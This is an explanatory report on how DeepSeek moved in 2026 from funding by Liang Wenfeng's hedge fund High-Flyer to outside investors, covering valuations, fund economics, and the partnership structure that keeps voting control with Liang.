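# DeepSeek's move from High-Flyer's money to outside investors in 2026

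## DeepSeek, High-Flyer and the events of 2026

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence laboratory in Hangzhou, China. It builds large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, and publishes them for anyone to download. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 and funded it for three years with his own money and that of High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded. In June 2026 DeepSeek took money from outside investors for the first time, in a round of about 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Liang contributed 20 billion yuan of that, and outside investors contributed about 31 billion. A second round of about 105.5 billion yuan followed in October, and the company is preparing to list its shares in Shanghai in 2027.

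High-Flyer is a quantitative fund, meaning computer models pick its trades. SiliconANGLE's *China’s DeepSeek reportedly raises $7.4B in funding at $50B+ valuation* (2026) calls DeepSeek a subsidiary of the fund, but the two are legally separate companies, and Liang controls both. DeepSeek had about 300 employees in September 2026, according to the Chinese financial portal 金融界's *新股消息* (2026), and had just announced that it would hire 150 more.

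The press has reported several reasons for DeepSeek to seek outside money: too few chips, researchers leaving for rivals that offered them stock options, and the cost of serving a growing number of users. In late June, The Information, a US technology news site, reported that Mythos, a model from the American laboratory Anthropic, had "spooked" DeepSeek into raising funds. However, Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush*, wrote that DeepSeek did not really need outside money, since High-Flyer could pay for years of research.

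DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, when it released R1, a reasoning model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. R1 came close in quality to o1, which the American company OpenAI had released the month before, and according to SiliconANGLE it could answer requests with a fraction of the hardware. Investors feared that AI might need fewer chips than they had assumed and sold chip stocks. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, briefly lost 15% of its market value. DeepSeek's chatbot app meanwhile climbed to the top of Apple's US App Store, as the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich told a congressional committee that April (*Testimony of Dr. Julia Stoyanovich*, 2025). President Trump called the episode a "wake-up call" (Center for AI Policy, *A ‘Wake-up Call’ for AI*, 2025).

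### Training, tokens, open weights and valuations

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine what text the model produces from a given input. In a guide for its users, DeepSeek divides a model's life into two stages, training and inference. During training, an algorithm gradually adjusts the billions or trillions of weights, first using huge amounts of text and then using selected questions and answers. During inference, the finished model takes the user's input, computes a likely next piece of text, adds it, and repeats the step until the answer is complete.

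Training and inference both use compute, meaning chips and time on them. Training is a large expense that comes before the first customer. Inference costs a little for each request, so a company that sells a model below cost loses more money as use grows.

The industry measures almost everything in tokens, which are pieces of text about a word or part of a word long. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, the large model it released in April 2026, on more than 32 trillion tokens, and a single prompt to that model can hold a million. Users can reach DeepSeek's models through a free chatbot, but other companies mostly use the paid API. Their software sends text to DeepSeek's servers and gets the answer back, and they pay by the token. In the performance figures DeepSeek published for its V4.1-Flash model in December, the average input was about 98,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel, according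 to the Chinese journalist 郑 (2026), in *AI周报|DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策；预测市场平台显示黄仁勋离职概率走高*.

Customers can also do without DeepSeek's servers, because the company publishes its models' weights, and the code needed to run them, under the MIT License, which allows nearly any use, including commercial use. Such models are commonly called "open source", but *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), uses "open-weight" for models whose weights anyone may download, use and modify. It notes that many people would reserve "open source" for models whose makers also share the training data and training code, which few do. Under the license, another firm can run a DeepSeek model on its own machines, charge for it, and owe DeepSeek nothing. In June, Microsoft was considering a customized version of DeepSeek's V4 for one of its Copilot products, according to an Axios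 report that SiliconANGLE relayed.

A company's pre-money valuation is what the parties agree it is worth before the new money goes in, and its post-money valuation is that figure plus the new money. Press reports put DeepSeek's post-money valuation in the second round at 615.5 billion yuan. Subtracting the 105.5 billion of new money gives a pre-money valuation of 510 billion. The new investors' share is the new money divided by the post-money valuation, or about 17%.

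Confusing pre-money and post-money valuations can make a company seem to have gained value when it has only received cash. The fair comparison is between the post-money valuation of one round and the pre-money valuation of the next. *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* (2026), from the Chinese business column 字母榜, made this comparison in July, between $52 billion after the June round and a target of at least 480 billion yuan (about $71 billion) before the second. The minimum target was 37% higher than the valuation a month earlier, excluding any new cash.

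### Timeline

- April 2026: The first reports of funding talks with outside investors appeared.
- 20 May: Liang spoke to investors for nearly four hours.
- 15 June: The Information reported that the first round had closed.
- 14 July: Bloomberg reported preparations for a stock market listing, in a story relayed by 华尔街见闻's *报道：Deepseek准备最快今年申请IPO*, and The Information reported plans for a second round.
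- July: A transcript of the 20 May meeting leaked, and DeepSeek reportedly suspended the second round.
- 25 August: The second round was moving again at full speed, according to The Information.
- September: DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash.
- 15 September: Reuters reported that DeepSeek planned to hire its first chief financial officer, the venture investor Yan Wentao, in a story carried as AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek hires dealmaker as CFO ahead of possible IPO* (2026).
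- 22 October: The Wall Street Journal reported the second round complete at $15 billion, as relayed in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026).
- 17 November: China's company register recorded the new investors, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地*.
- 1 December: DeepSeek published the code with which it runs its models on Huawei's Ascend chips, as 郑 reported.
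- 3 December: DeepSeek published a risk policy under which its most capable models must meet safety conditions before it releases their weights, the subject of TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).
- 2027: DeepSeek plans to list on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies. Gordon gives the second quarter as the earliest date, while the Wall Street Journal's October report spoke of early in the year.

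### Where the figures come from

Almost every sum in this story comes from unnamed sources. The Information cited two people with direct knowledge on the closing of the first round, three people on the plan for the second, and two on DeepSeek's revenue and losses. Bloomberg reported in October that the second round had reached 100 billion yuan, but Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports DeepSeek Round at 100 Billion Yuan, About Twice June Raise* (2026). Dozens of articles in Chinese and English repeat such reports, so a widely published figure may still come from only two people.

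Reported figures for the second round also changed between July and October, so each one needs a date. In mid-July The Information put the round at 50 billion yuan, while 字母榜, citing foreign media, gave a minimum of 10 billion and said the total could be several times that. In September 金融界 still reported 50 billion and said the round was nearly finished. By late October the reported figure was 100 billion, and then 105.5 billion. These reports need not contradict one another, since 钛媒体 says DeepSeek twice raised its target because investors wanted more than was on offer.

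The company register is the best independent check on the round's reported size and valuation. DeepSeek had still not disclosed the size on 20 November, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*, and it is not in the filing either. The register does show that the 31 new investors hold their shares through one partnership, which owns 17.265% of DeepSeek, close to the 17.1% implied by the reported figures. On its own, this confirms only the ratio of money raised to valuation, because half the money at half the valuation would have bought the same stake.

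The investors' individual shares are stronger evidence of the second round's size. On 30 October The Information reported that the internet company Tencent had put in 10 billion yuan, and that the battery maker CATL and its chairman had together put in the same amount, according to a summary in 金融界's *曝DeepSeek第二轮融资1055亿元* (2026). The register entry, which came more than two weeks later, shows Tencent and three CATL funds holding identical shares of the partnership, 9.5653% each, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). If 10 billion yuan bought that share, the whole partnership put in about 104.5 billion. The Information's sources evidently knew the deal, and the total for the round is about as reliable as it can be without the company's confirmation.

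No such check exists for revenue, losses or spending on chips, though better evidence may come soon. Bloomberg reported in July that DeepSeek was working with accountants to finish its financial statements by the end of December, which it must do before it can apply to list. A prospectus would make audited accounts public.

The May 20 transcript needs more caution than any of these reports. It is the fullest record of Liang explaining why DeepSeek wanted outside capital, but DeepSeek has not confirmed it. Speech-recognition software produced the text, which contains wrong names and figures. It also does not separate the speakers, so a sentence that sounds like Liang may have come from an investor in the room. Tencent Tech, a news outlet of Tencent, which invested in both rounds, published an edited version of 118 remarks. That version is easier to read, but somebody had to decide which words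 were Liang's, and editing cannot recover what the software misheard.

The general drift of the leaked transcript is credible. On 18 June, before the leak, Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang had repeatedly told investors in May that he was committed to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people in all areas. In mid-July 字母榜 likewise reported that DeepSeek's managers had told potential investors that research would come before short-term commercial projects. The transcript can therefore serve as evidence of the reasons Liang gave, though he was asking the audience for money. Its exact figures and wording need confirmation from a second source. The English version on 36Kr, a Chinese technology news site, also inflates amounts in yuan tenfold.

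## How High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek, and why it refused investors

Until June 2026, DeepSeek had no outside investors. Liang or High-Flyer covered whatever DeepSeek's own sales did not, either with money or with machines that High-Flyer already owned. Three early High-Flyer executives who, like Liang, had studied at Zhejiang University also held stakes in DeepSeek, totalling about 9.5% in October 2026, according to 投资界's *梁文锋带飞同学* (2026).

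High-Flyer's budget, High-Flyer's chips and Liang's own wealth have different limits, though reports often treat the fund and its founder as a single source of money. The budget depends on what the fund earns each year. High-Flyer bought the chips in a single purchase, and they kept working through the fund's bad years. Liang's wealth can cover one very large payment, such as the 20 billion yuan in June, but probably not the same payment every year.

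The best evidence for the budget is Liang's May 2023 interview with the Chinese business outlet Waves. When 于 (2023), in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, asked where the research money would come from, Liang answered that High-Flyer was "one of our funders" and had an adequate research budget. Liang added that High-Flyer also gave hundreds of millions of yuan a year to charity and could change that if necessary. No published accounts show how much the fund passed on to DeepSeek over the next three years, so any estimate has to start from what High-Flyer could earn.

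### How much High-Flyer can earn in a year

Liang started in 2008, as a graduate student, with about 80,000 yuan and the idea of applying machine learning to trading. China had almost no quantitative trading industry then. He and some fellow students cracked the interfaces of stock-quotation software and collected price data by hand, according to 凤凰AI研究院's *梁文锋，只想用座机* (2026). In 2013 Liang and a classmate, Xu Jin, set up their first investment firm, and High-Flyer followed in 2015. By 2021 High-Flyer managed 100 billion yuan. It then closed its funds to new money, and 华尔街见闻 reported that it kept subscriptions restricted for years afterwards.

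A fund of this kind charges its clients a management fee, which is a small percentage of the assets each year regardless of results, and a performance fee, which is a share of the gains. In January, Bloomberg's *DeepSeek founder Liang’s funds surge 57% as China quants boom* (2026) quoted an estimate by Li Minghong, an investment director at another Chinese fund company, that High-Flyer could have taken in more than $700 million for 2025. Li assumed a 1% management fee and a 20% performance fee. High-Flyer managed over 70 billion yuan at the time, and its funds returned 56.6% on average in 2025.

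The estimate is easy to check. If no money came in or went out, a fund that ended the year with 70 billion yuan after a 56.6% gain started with about 45 billion and made about 25 billion. A fifth of that gain is 5 billion yuan, and the management fee adds about 0.6 billion, for a total of about 5.6 billion yuan, or $800 million.

The latest figure for High-Flyer's assets is higher. 东方财富网's *最新出炉！2026三季度百亿量化私募管理规模一览* (2026) put it between 80 and 90 billion yuan at the end of September. The table below applies three returns to the midpoint, 85 billion yuan. The first is the 2025 average. The second is 25%, one High-Flyer product's yearly average over eight years, according to 金石杂谈's *太惨烈！幻方也撑不住了，小盘策略单周净值暴跌10%，发生了什么* (2026). The third is an 18.6% loss, which another product had recorded in 2026 by 30 October, according to 中国经济网's *每日经济新闻：幻方量化部分产品大幅回撤 单月跌超15%* (2026).

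| Return on 85 billion yuan | Fees, if clients own all of it | Fees and investment result, if High-Flyer owns half |
|---|---|---|
| +56.6% | 10.5 billion yuan | 29.3 billion yuan |
| +25% | 5.1 billion yuan | 13.2 billion yuan |
| −18.6% | 0.85 billion yuan | −7.5 billion yuan |

Fees are only part of High-Flyer's income, so the last column accounts for the firm's own money, on which it keeps the whole gain and bears the whole loss. 华尔街见闻 reported that people in the industry have long believed High-Flyer's own share is quite high, but nobody outside knows the figure, and the half in the table is only an illustration. All the amounts are before salaries and tax. Gains on the firm's own money are also held in shares, and taking them out to pay for AI leaves less capital to earn the next year's gains.

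The asset figure is uncertain too. Industry estimates in July, based on the size of High-Flyer's orders for newly listed shares, put its peak assets near or above 140 billion yuan, though that total may combine clients' money with the firm's own and that of affiliates. Using that figure would raise every amount in the table by about two thirds. But several products lost 15% to 20% in October, so the assets are now probably well below 85 billion. High-Flyer probably earns around 5 billion yuan in fees in an ordinary year, twice that in a very good one and less than 1 billion in a bad one. Its gain or loss on its own capital is unknown and could be much larger.

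### The Firefly clusters

High-Flyer had already spent part of the money on hardware before DeepSeek existed. According to 于, it had 100 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train AI models) in 2015, about 1,000 in 2019 and about 10,000 by 2021. High-Flyer kept the first few hundred in a commercial data centre, then built its own server rooms when the data centre could no longer meet its needs.

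High-Flyer set up an AI company in 2019 and built Firefly I, a supercomputer with 1,100 GPUs, for about 200 million yuan. Firefly II followed in 2021, with about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, and cost 1 billion yuan. At the 1% rate Li assumed, one year's management fee on 100 billion yuan would have covered Firefly II. Liang put annual electricity and maintenance at about 1% of the hardware cost, or roughly 10 million yuan for Firefly II.

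Liang said that a few cards would have been enough for purely quantitative investing, and that the main reason for buying more was curiosity about the limits of AI. People who met Liang at the time were puzzled. *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek* (Ma, 2025) relays a Financial Times account in which one business partner remembered "this very nerdy guy with a terrible hairstyle" talking about a 10,000-chip cluster. The partner had thought only giants such as ByteDance and Alibaba could build one.

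The timing of High-Flyer's A100 purchases mattered more than the money, because it bought the chips before the United States began restricting exports of AI chips to China. When ChatGPT set off a rush in late 2022, no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 GPUs, by one Chinese magazine's count, and High-Flyer was one of them. DeepSeek could therefore start in 2023 with a cluster that a new company could hardly have bought at any price. How much compute it gained later is disputed. The chip analyst Dylan Patel guessed that it had more than 50,000 of Nvidia's newer Hopper chips, according to the introduction to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China’s AI Race*, an annotated translation of Liang's second Waves interview.

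### Liang's case against investors

Liang did look for outside money at first. In the 2023 interview, Yu said that just entering the race took $300 million. Liang replied that DeepSeek was talking to various funders, but many venture capital firms had doubts about paying for research. He said they needed an exit, a chance to sell their stake at a profit, and wanted products on the market as soon as possible, so a company that put research first would find it hard to raise money from them.

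The argument depends on the difference between copying a model and doing research. Liang said copying is cheap because a competent team can use published papers and code to reproduce a model in a few training runs. Research needs more compute and better people because it involves many experiments and comparisons, most of which produce nothing to sell. When asked for a commercial justification, Liang said there probably was none, since basic research earns a very low return. Liang believed OpenAI's first backers had not been thinking of returns either.

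So in 2023 at least half of the refusal came from the investors. Both sides could see that the deal was a poor fit, because venture funds have to return other people's money within a set number of years, and Liang was offering them a laboratory with no product plan and no date for one.

By July 2024, when Waves interviewed Liang again, DeepSeek was better known and Liang sounded more confident. Liang said the company had no plans to raise money in the short term. "Money has never been the problem for us," Liang said, in ChinaTalk's translation, and named the bans on shipments of advanced chips as the real obstacle. Liang also argued that more investment would not bring more innovation, because if it did, the big firms would already have a monopoly on innovation.

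This was a fair description of a laboratory with a rich parent company and no legal way to buy the best chips, but more money could still be useful. In the same interview, Liang estimated that Chinese developers needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed a factor of two to weaker model designs and training methods, and another factor of two to getting less out of their data. A laboratory can close such a gap with better methods, as Liang wanted to do, or make up for it with more machines. His position in 2024 made sense as long as better methods were working and the laboratory had enough chips for its experiments.

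*Revisiting Liang Wenfeng’s Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point* (2026) sums up Liang's earlier position as "no financing, no IPO, no commercialization" and treats the June round as its reversal. That summary describes DeepSeek's behaviour well enough, but Liang's own words were less absolute. In 2023 Liang was approaching funders and thought that publishing results was compatible with commercialization. In 2024 DeepSeek was already selling access to its models at a small margin, and Liang ruled out fundraising only for the time being. In the unconfirmed May 20 transcript, Liang opens the meeting by telling investors that the founders had never set out to get rich or to list the company. A company whose founders have those motives can still raise money when its plans get more expensive.

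### What the arrangement allowed

Chi Yu, a doctoral student, joined DeepSeek as a research intern in July 2023, the month the company was registered, and stayed for a year. Nobody there was working yet on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. "You teach me reinforcement learning," Liang said, as Chi recalled to 中国新闻周刊's *再次炸场，梁文锋的克制与代价* (2026). Chi built the first version of the software for it largely alone, and Liang assigned more researchers once it worked. At weekly meetings Liang asked sharp technical questions but let people try their own approach first. DeepSeek set no performance targets, paid better than many competitors, and had so few staff that each person had a lot of compute.

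Chi is only one former intern and spoke after DeepSeek had become famous, but the account fits what Liang had said earlier. Anyone with an idea could use the training clusters without asking for approval, and nobody had to show that an experiment would lead to a product. The clearest result is multi-head latent attention, a design DeepSeek published with its V2 model in May 2024. A language model has to keep a record of the text it has already processed, which takes up a lot of memory. The new design needed only 5% to 13% as much memory for this as the usual one, according to ChinaTalk's translation. It began as a young researcher's personal interest, and a team then spent months getting it to work. Liang said DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing the method for anyone to copy, and that doing so was good for its standing among engineers.

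DeepSeek also did very little product work. Of the seven large-model start-ups that Waves counted in China in 2024, it was the only one that made no consumer applications. An investor expecting a share of future profits would have had good reason to object to that, and perhaps also to the publishing.

High-Flyer's money was only part of the cause. Liang also brought DeepSeek's lack of performance targets from the fund, which set none even for its sales staff. Self-funding left the choice between research and products entirely to Liang, and he preferred research, whereas other rich owners have set up laboratories and pressed them for products.

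### One person and one market

Relying on High-Flyer alone was also a weakness. If Liang had lost interest, fallen out with High-Flyer's other owners or misjudged how much compute DeepSeek needed, the company would have had no other backer to make up the shortfall. Because DeepSeek had never sold shares to outsiders, its shares also had no market price, which made it hard to give staff options they could value.

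Liang's ability to pay depended on Chinese share prices, and more so after 2024. Until then High-Flyer also ran market-neutral products, which combine shares with bets against the index so that a general fall does little damage. Bloomberg reported that the firm gave these up in 2024 and went "all-in" on funds that hold shares and try to beat an index. These funds did very well when the market rose in 2025, but they also lose value when it falls.

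In 2021, when High-Flyer managed about 90 billion yuan, it told clients it was "deeply guilty" over record losses from badly timed trades, according to Caproasia. Fortune (2025) reports that regulators later tightened the rules on quantitative trading, and that High-Flyer and many of its competitors lost money. It put High-Flyer's assets in January 2025 at $8 billion.

High-Flyer's products did worse in the second half of 2026. All nine in a public database lost more than 20% in July alone, and eight were down for the year by the end of the month, according to 李 (2026), in *梁文锋旗下幻方量化，多只产品年内收益转负，9只产品7月跌幅超过20%*. Further losses of 15% to 20% followed in October. In the last week of that month, one product fell 10%, while the index of smaller companies it tries to beat fell 8.5%.

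Quantitative managers told 中国证券报, in *超额收益大缩水，3万亿量化私募求解阿尔法困局* (2026), that their models had favoured technology and small companies in the first half of the year, and that the shares behind those gains later caused their losses. They said too many funds used similar data and signals and tried to sell at about the same time. Trading volume then dropped, which made each sale more expensive. They said the industry's growth past 3 trillion yuan had made all of these problems worse.

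This pattern is a particular problem for DeepSeek because High-Flyer seems to have lost most when investors turned against technology shares. An AI company would also find it hardest to raise money elsewhere at those times, so DeepSeek would struggle to replace any funding High-Flyer could no longer provide.

### The "Liang cycle"

Many small investors in China dislike quantitative funds, which trade faster and have better data. In July 2026 this resentment spread to DeepSeek, after the memory-chip maker CXMT listed in Shanghai and people noticed that 194 High-Flyer products had subscribed to its new shares. The funds paid about 175 million yuan for the shares, 华尔街见闻 reported, and at the first day's highest price had a paper profit of nearly 1 billion yuan. High-Flyer had also bought into the robot maker Unitree before its listing, according to Channelchek's *DeepSeek’s Founder Is Playing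 a Different Game With His Hedge Fund*.

A theory called the "Liang cycle", a pun on the Chinese for "virtuous circle", then spread on the Chinese internet. It claimed that High-Flyer repeatedly took money from small investors in the stock market and gave it to DeepSeek, which used it to undercut every competitor and try to drive OpenAI and Anthropic out of business.

真故研究室's *从“梁圣”到“梁子”，梁文锋风评演进史* (2026) rejects the theory, arguing that High-Flyer is not Liang's private wallet, that DeepSeek is a separate company, and that the fund's current profit does not determine DeepSeek's future API prices. This argument is sound on prices, but it does not refute the first step in the theory, because the same article describes High-Flyer's trading profits as DeepSeek's "angel round", a start-up's first funding. Liang had said much the same in 2023.

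Whether those profits came from small investors is harder to settle. The New York Times, as cited by Fortune, found that High-Flyer had succeeded by exploiting the impulsive trading of the individuals who dominate China's stock market. In a 2019 speech translated by Geopolitechs, Liang said that quantitative funds earn what human traders, especially those who trade on price patterns, used to earn, while ordinary people can buy an index fund and keep the general rise of the market. That defence works for people who hold index funds, but in a market full of individuals who pick their own shares, many of the losing traders must be small investors.

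Some also blamed quantitative funds for the July crash itself. 秦朔朋友圈's *到底是不是量化惹的祸？* (2026) concludes that outside shocks, profit-taking and the pull of new listings started the fall, and that automatic selling by funds with similar strategies made it deeper. The funds' defenders said that the funds had lost heavily too, but the article finds this argument weak because those losses don't show who caused the crash.

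### Did DeepSeek need the money?

Gordon's claim that DeepSeek did not really need outside money looks right for 2023 to 2025. The company was small, and the first clusters were already paid for. Even in an ordinary year, High-Flyer's fees, about 5 billion yuan by the estimate above, would have covered much of DeepSeek's costs, and High-Flyer's 2025 results were far better than ordinary.

High-Flyer's fees look too small to pay for what DeepSeek planned next. DeepSeek reportedly aims to spend 20 billion yuan a year on chips, and fees in an ordinary year would cover about a quarter of that. In a year like 2025, fees would cover half, and High-Flyer could cover the rest only if a large part of the fund were its own money. In a year like 2026, fees would cover very little. The outside investors' 31 billion yuan in June equals roughly six ordinary years of fees.

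Liang and the other owners might still have been able to provide such a sum once. If they owned half of the money in an 85 billion yuan fund, they would have more than 42 billion. But they would have had to take most of it out of the business that produced the income, on top of the 20 billion Liang was already putting in, and they would still have had to pay for the next year's chips.

DeepSeek first raised outside money in June, after High-Flyer's excellent 2025 and before the July crash, so the fund's losses cannot explain that round. The timing suggests that DeepSeek's plans had come to require more money than the fund could provide.

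## The June 2026 round: outside money without outside control

In June 2026 DeepSeek sold outside investors a share of its future value and some information about its business, but hardly any votes on matters such as who runs the company and whether it may issue more shares. Outside investors in a private company usually get some control. Venture capital funds normally ask for all three, and often for a board seat and a veto over major decisions as well.

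Yang, Liu and Osawa (2026) reported in The Information's *DeepSeek Closes Record $7 Billion-Plus Funding with Unusual Deal Structure* that most investors had to put their money into a limited partnership that Liang manages, and could not buy shares in DeepSeek itself. They have no vote and cannot sell for five years, according to Reuters' *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure* (2026), which relayed the report but could not verify it. Sun (2026) wrote in *Seven Questions About DeepSeek's Over 50 Billion Yuan Financing Round* that in return they get preferential access to financial information and priority if DeepSeek raises more money.

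The one exception is the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which belongs to the Chinese state. It bought its shares directly from DeepSeek, can vote them, and has no lock-up.

### How the partnership separates money from votes

A limited partnership has a general partner, who runs it, and limited partners, who contribute money and share in the gains. The limited partners can lose no more than they put in, as long as they stay out of management. In DeepSeek's case, the partnership is a Hangzhou firm named Chengli. Its general partner is another firm, Chengce, and Liang owns 99% of Chengce, according to Yicai's report on the register entries.

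Tencent, for example, invested in Chengli, which used the money to buy DeepSeek shares. If DeepSeek becomes more valuable, so does Tencent's stake in Chengli. But as the shareholder, Chengli casts the votes, and Liang decides how. The investors' money therefore increased the number of votes Liang directs.

The arrangement also limits what investors can find out. Under Chinese law, a direct shareholder may read a company's financial reports and minutes and can ask to inspect its books. A limited partner has a legal right to see only the partnership's books, which would show little beyond a block of DeepSeek shares. Any further access depends on what DeepSeek promised in the contract, which nobody has published.

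If the five-year lock-up runs from the closing, it ends in mid-2031, about four years after DeepSeek's planned listing. The investors would be unable to sell during those four years, even though the shares would be publicly traded. It is also unclear whether they can demand their shares when the lock-up ends or must wait for Liang to sell.

The company register supports the main outline. 东方财富网 reported that on 15 July the register showed two new shareholders, Chengli and the state fund, with the state fund holding about 0.28%. In November, *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) again described the first-round investors in the partnership as having no votes, and said the second round followed the same model. The lock-up and the information rights do not appear in the register, so the only evidence for them is press reports.

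Some of the money came from companies even further removed from any vote. A subsidiary of Anhui Korrun, a listed Chinese luggage maker, committed 40 million yuan to a fund run by the venture capital firm Monolith, and the money then passed through Liang's partnership to DeepSeek. Under the fund's rules, set out in Korrun's filing of 1 June, the manager alone chooses the investments and votes the shares. The limited partners can call a meeting but may not discuss possible investments there, and Korrun has no veto. The filing mentions only a plan to invest in AI companies and does not name DeepSeek.

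After Korrun's share price rose steeply for three days in mid-July, the company had to state in a second notice that it indirectly owned 0.0114% of DeepSeek, that this was a purely financial investment, and that it might lose the money.

### Who paid, and for how much of the company

The table lists each reported contribution and its percentage of 350.88 billion yuan, the post-money valuation implied by a July filing. NetEase is a games company, JD.com an online retailer, and IDG Capital a venture capital firm.

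| Investor | Billions of yuan | Share of post-money valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 | 5.7% |
| Tencent | 10 | 2.9% |
| CATL and its affiliate | 5 | 1.4% |
| NetEase, JD.com, Monolith and IDG Capital | 3 each | 0.9% each |
| Two other funds | 1.5 each | 0.4% each |
| State AI fund | 0.98 | 0.3% |
| All outside investors | 30.98 | 8.8% |
| Whole round | 50.98 | 14.5% |

Liang contributed 39% of the round, by far the largest share though not a majority. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) called this "a controlling share of the raise", but Liang's control of DeepSeek did not depend on it. Liang already held most of the company, and the outside investors together were buying less than a tenth.

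The state's AI fund supplied a surprisingly small share of the money, about 2%. In May the Financial Times had reported that a different state fund, the one China uses to support its chip industry, was in talks to lead the round. Fortune (2026) reported that the Chinese government had already made the first outside investment in DeepSeek. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek Financing Story*, heard that the AI fund had given up part of its allocation, apparently to stay below 1 billion yuan, and that this allowed Monolith to double its investment to 3 billion.

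### What the company was worth

The figure of 350.88 billion yuan also comes from Korrun, which disclosed on 16 July that Monolith's fund had paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect stake of 0.8265%. Dividing the price by the stake gives that value for the whole company, about $52 billion. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) likewise puts the post-money valuation at more than 350 billion yuan, based on the filing.

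AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars, notes that the filing does not specify whether the fund bought new or existing shares, or whether they carried special rights. The filing gives only the price of one transaction, so the valuation it implies should be treated with caution.

Two other purchases suggest that investors generally paid this price. Jiuan Medical, a medical device maker, disclosed that it had invested 750 million yuan for roughly 0.21%, which Reuters called broadly consistent with Korrun's numbers. Allowing for rounding, that implies a value between 349 and 366 billion yuan. The state fund invested 980 million yuan, and the register lists its stake as 0.28%, which implies a value between 344 and 356 billion yuan.

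The state fund therefore seems to have paid about the same price per share as the other investors, although its shares, unlike theirs, came with voting rights and no lock-up.

Several reports nevertheless gave quite different valuations:

- Yicai mentioned about 330 billion yuan post-money.
- Jiang had about 400 billion post-money from one source.
- Guiji Guancha Pro (2026), a Chinese technology publication, gave 367.5 billion pre-money, which would make about 418 billion post-money.
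- Capacity's *DeepSeek eyes $74bn valuation in fresh funding round ahead of China IPO* (2026) gave about 450 billion post-money.

The three higher figures do not fit the register. The state fund's money would have bought 0.245% of DeepSeek at a valuation of 400 billion yuan, 0.23% at 418 billion, and 0.22% at 450 billion. The 400 billion figure plausibly comes from someone taking 350 billion as the pre-money valuation and adding the round's 51 billion a second time. The 330 billion figure fits if one leaves out Liang's 20 billion. The 367.5 billion figure has no such simple explanation. It may date from an earlier stage of the talks, since the price under discussion had risen fivefold from $10 billion in April.

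### Liang's stake, and the puzzle of the 20 billion yuan

Liang had rearranged DeepSeek's ownership before the investors arrived. A Chinese company's registered capital is the nominal sum its owners commit to it, and each owner's part of that sum normally determines their stake. In April DeepSeek's registered capital rose from 10 million to 15 million yuan, and Liang supplied the whole increase. Liu reports in *DeepSeek Founder Raises Chinese AI Firm’s Registered Capital* that Liang's personal stake rose from 1% to 34%. The other 66% belonged to Ningbo Cheng'en, a partnership that had previously held 99%.

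Liang also owned most of Ningbo Cheng'en, so the real change was smaller than it looked. Counting both holdings, Liang ended up with 84.3% of DeepSeek. Assuming Liang's share of the older partnership had not changed, that total was about 76% before April, and the other owners' share fell from about 24% to 16%.

The 34% that Liang holds in his own name might matter because it gives him a veto, as the headline of Digitimes' *DeepSeek lifts capital by 50%, founder secures veto stake* indicates. A Chinese company needs two thirds of the votes to change its articles, raise its capital or merge, so anyone with more than a third can block those decisions. Liang could therefore do so without relying on Ningbo Cheng'en, where he has partners.

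The June round undid this almost at once by raising the registered capital to 16.4475 million yuan, which diluted Liang's personal stake to 31%, just below the threshold for a veto. However, Liang also directs the 8.5% that Chengli holds for the investors, and those shares restored the veto by bringing Liang's total to 39.5%.

The register also raises the question of whether Liang's 20 billion yuan bought new shares. The capital added in July makes up 8.8% of the new total, which is exactly what the outside investors' money alone should have bought. If Liang had also bought new shares at the same price, the registered capital would have risen to about 17.55 million. The 14.5% in the table is therefore the round's cash as a share of the valuation, not the portion of the company issued as new shares in July.

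It is unclear what Liang received for the 20 billion yuan. He may have put the money in without taking new shares, which would have benefited every other owner too. Or it may be what he actually paid for the shares he took in April. That is a guess, but 20 billion yuan for a third of the company would value it at 60 billion, or nearly $9 billion, close to the $10 billion valuation discussed in April. If so, Liang paid about a fifth of what the outsiders paid per share two months later. The prospectus should show what he received.

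### Does Liang hold every vote?

After the July change, Liang controlled 99.7% of the votes, with 31.0% held personally, 60.2% through Ningbo Cheng'en and 8.5% through Chengli. The state fund has the rest, though some accounts credit Liang with 100%.

The difference has no effect on any decision, because the state fund can neither pass nor block a resolution, whether the threshold is half of the votes or two thirds. The fund's other rights are worth more to it than its 0.28% of the votes. As a direct shareholder, it can attend shareholders' meetings and look at the accounts, and it could leave early because it has no lock-up.

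Liang would have controlled the vote in 2026 even without the partnership. If every outside investor had bought ordinary voting shares, they would have held 8.8% between them, against more than 91% for Liang's side. The partnership protects him against other powers of direct shareholders, who can sue over their treatment and bargain for a contractual veto even when they are a small minority. It also protects him as the outside stake grows. If a laboratory raises money every year and then lists its shares, outsiders could hold more than a third after several rounds. Liang established the principle that outside money would not bring control when the outside stake was still small.

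### Screening the investors' own backers

A person familiar with the deal told Sun that Liang's team had also required funds to reveal the true identities of their limited partners, so that no part of DeepSeek could end up with unknown owners.

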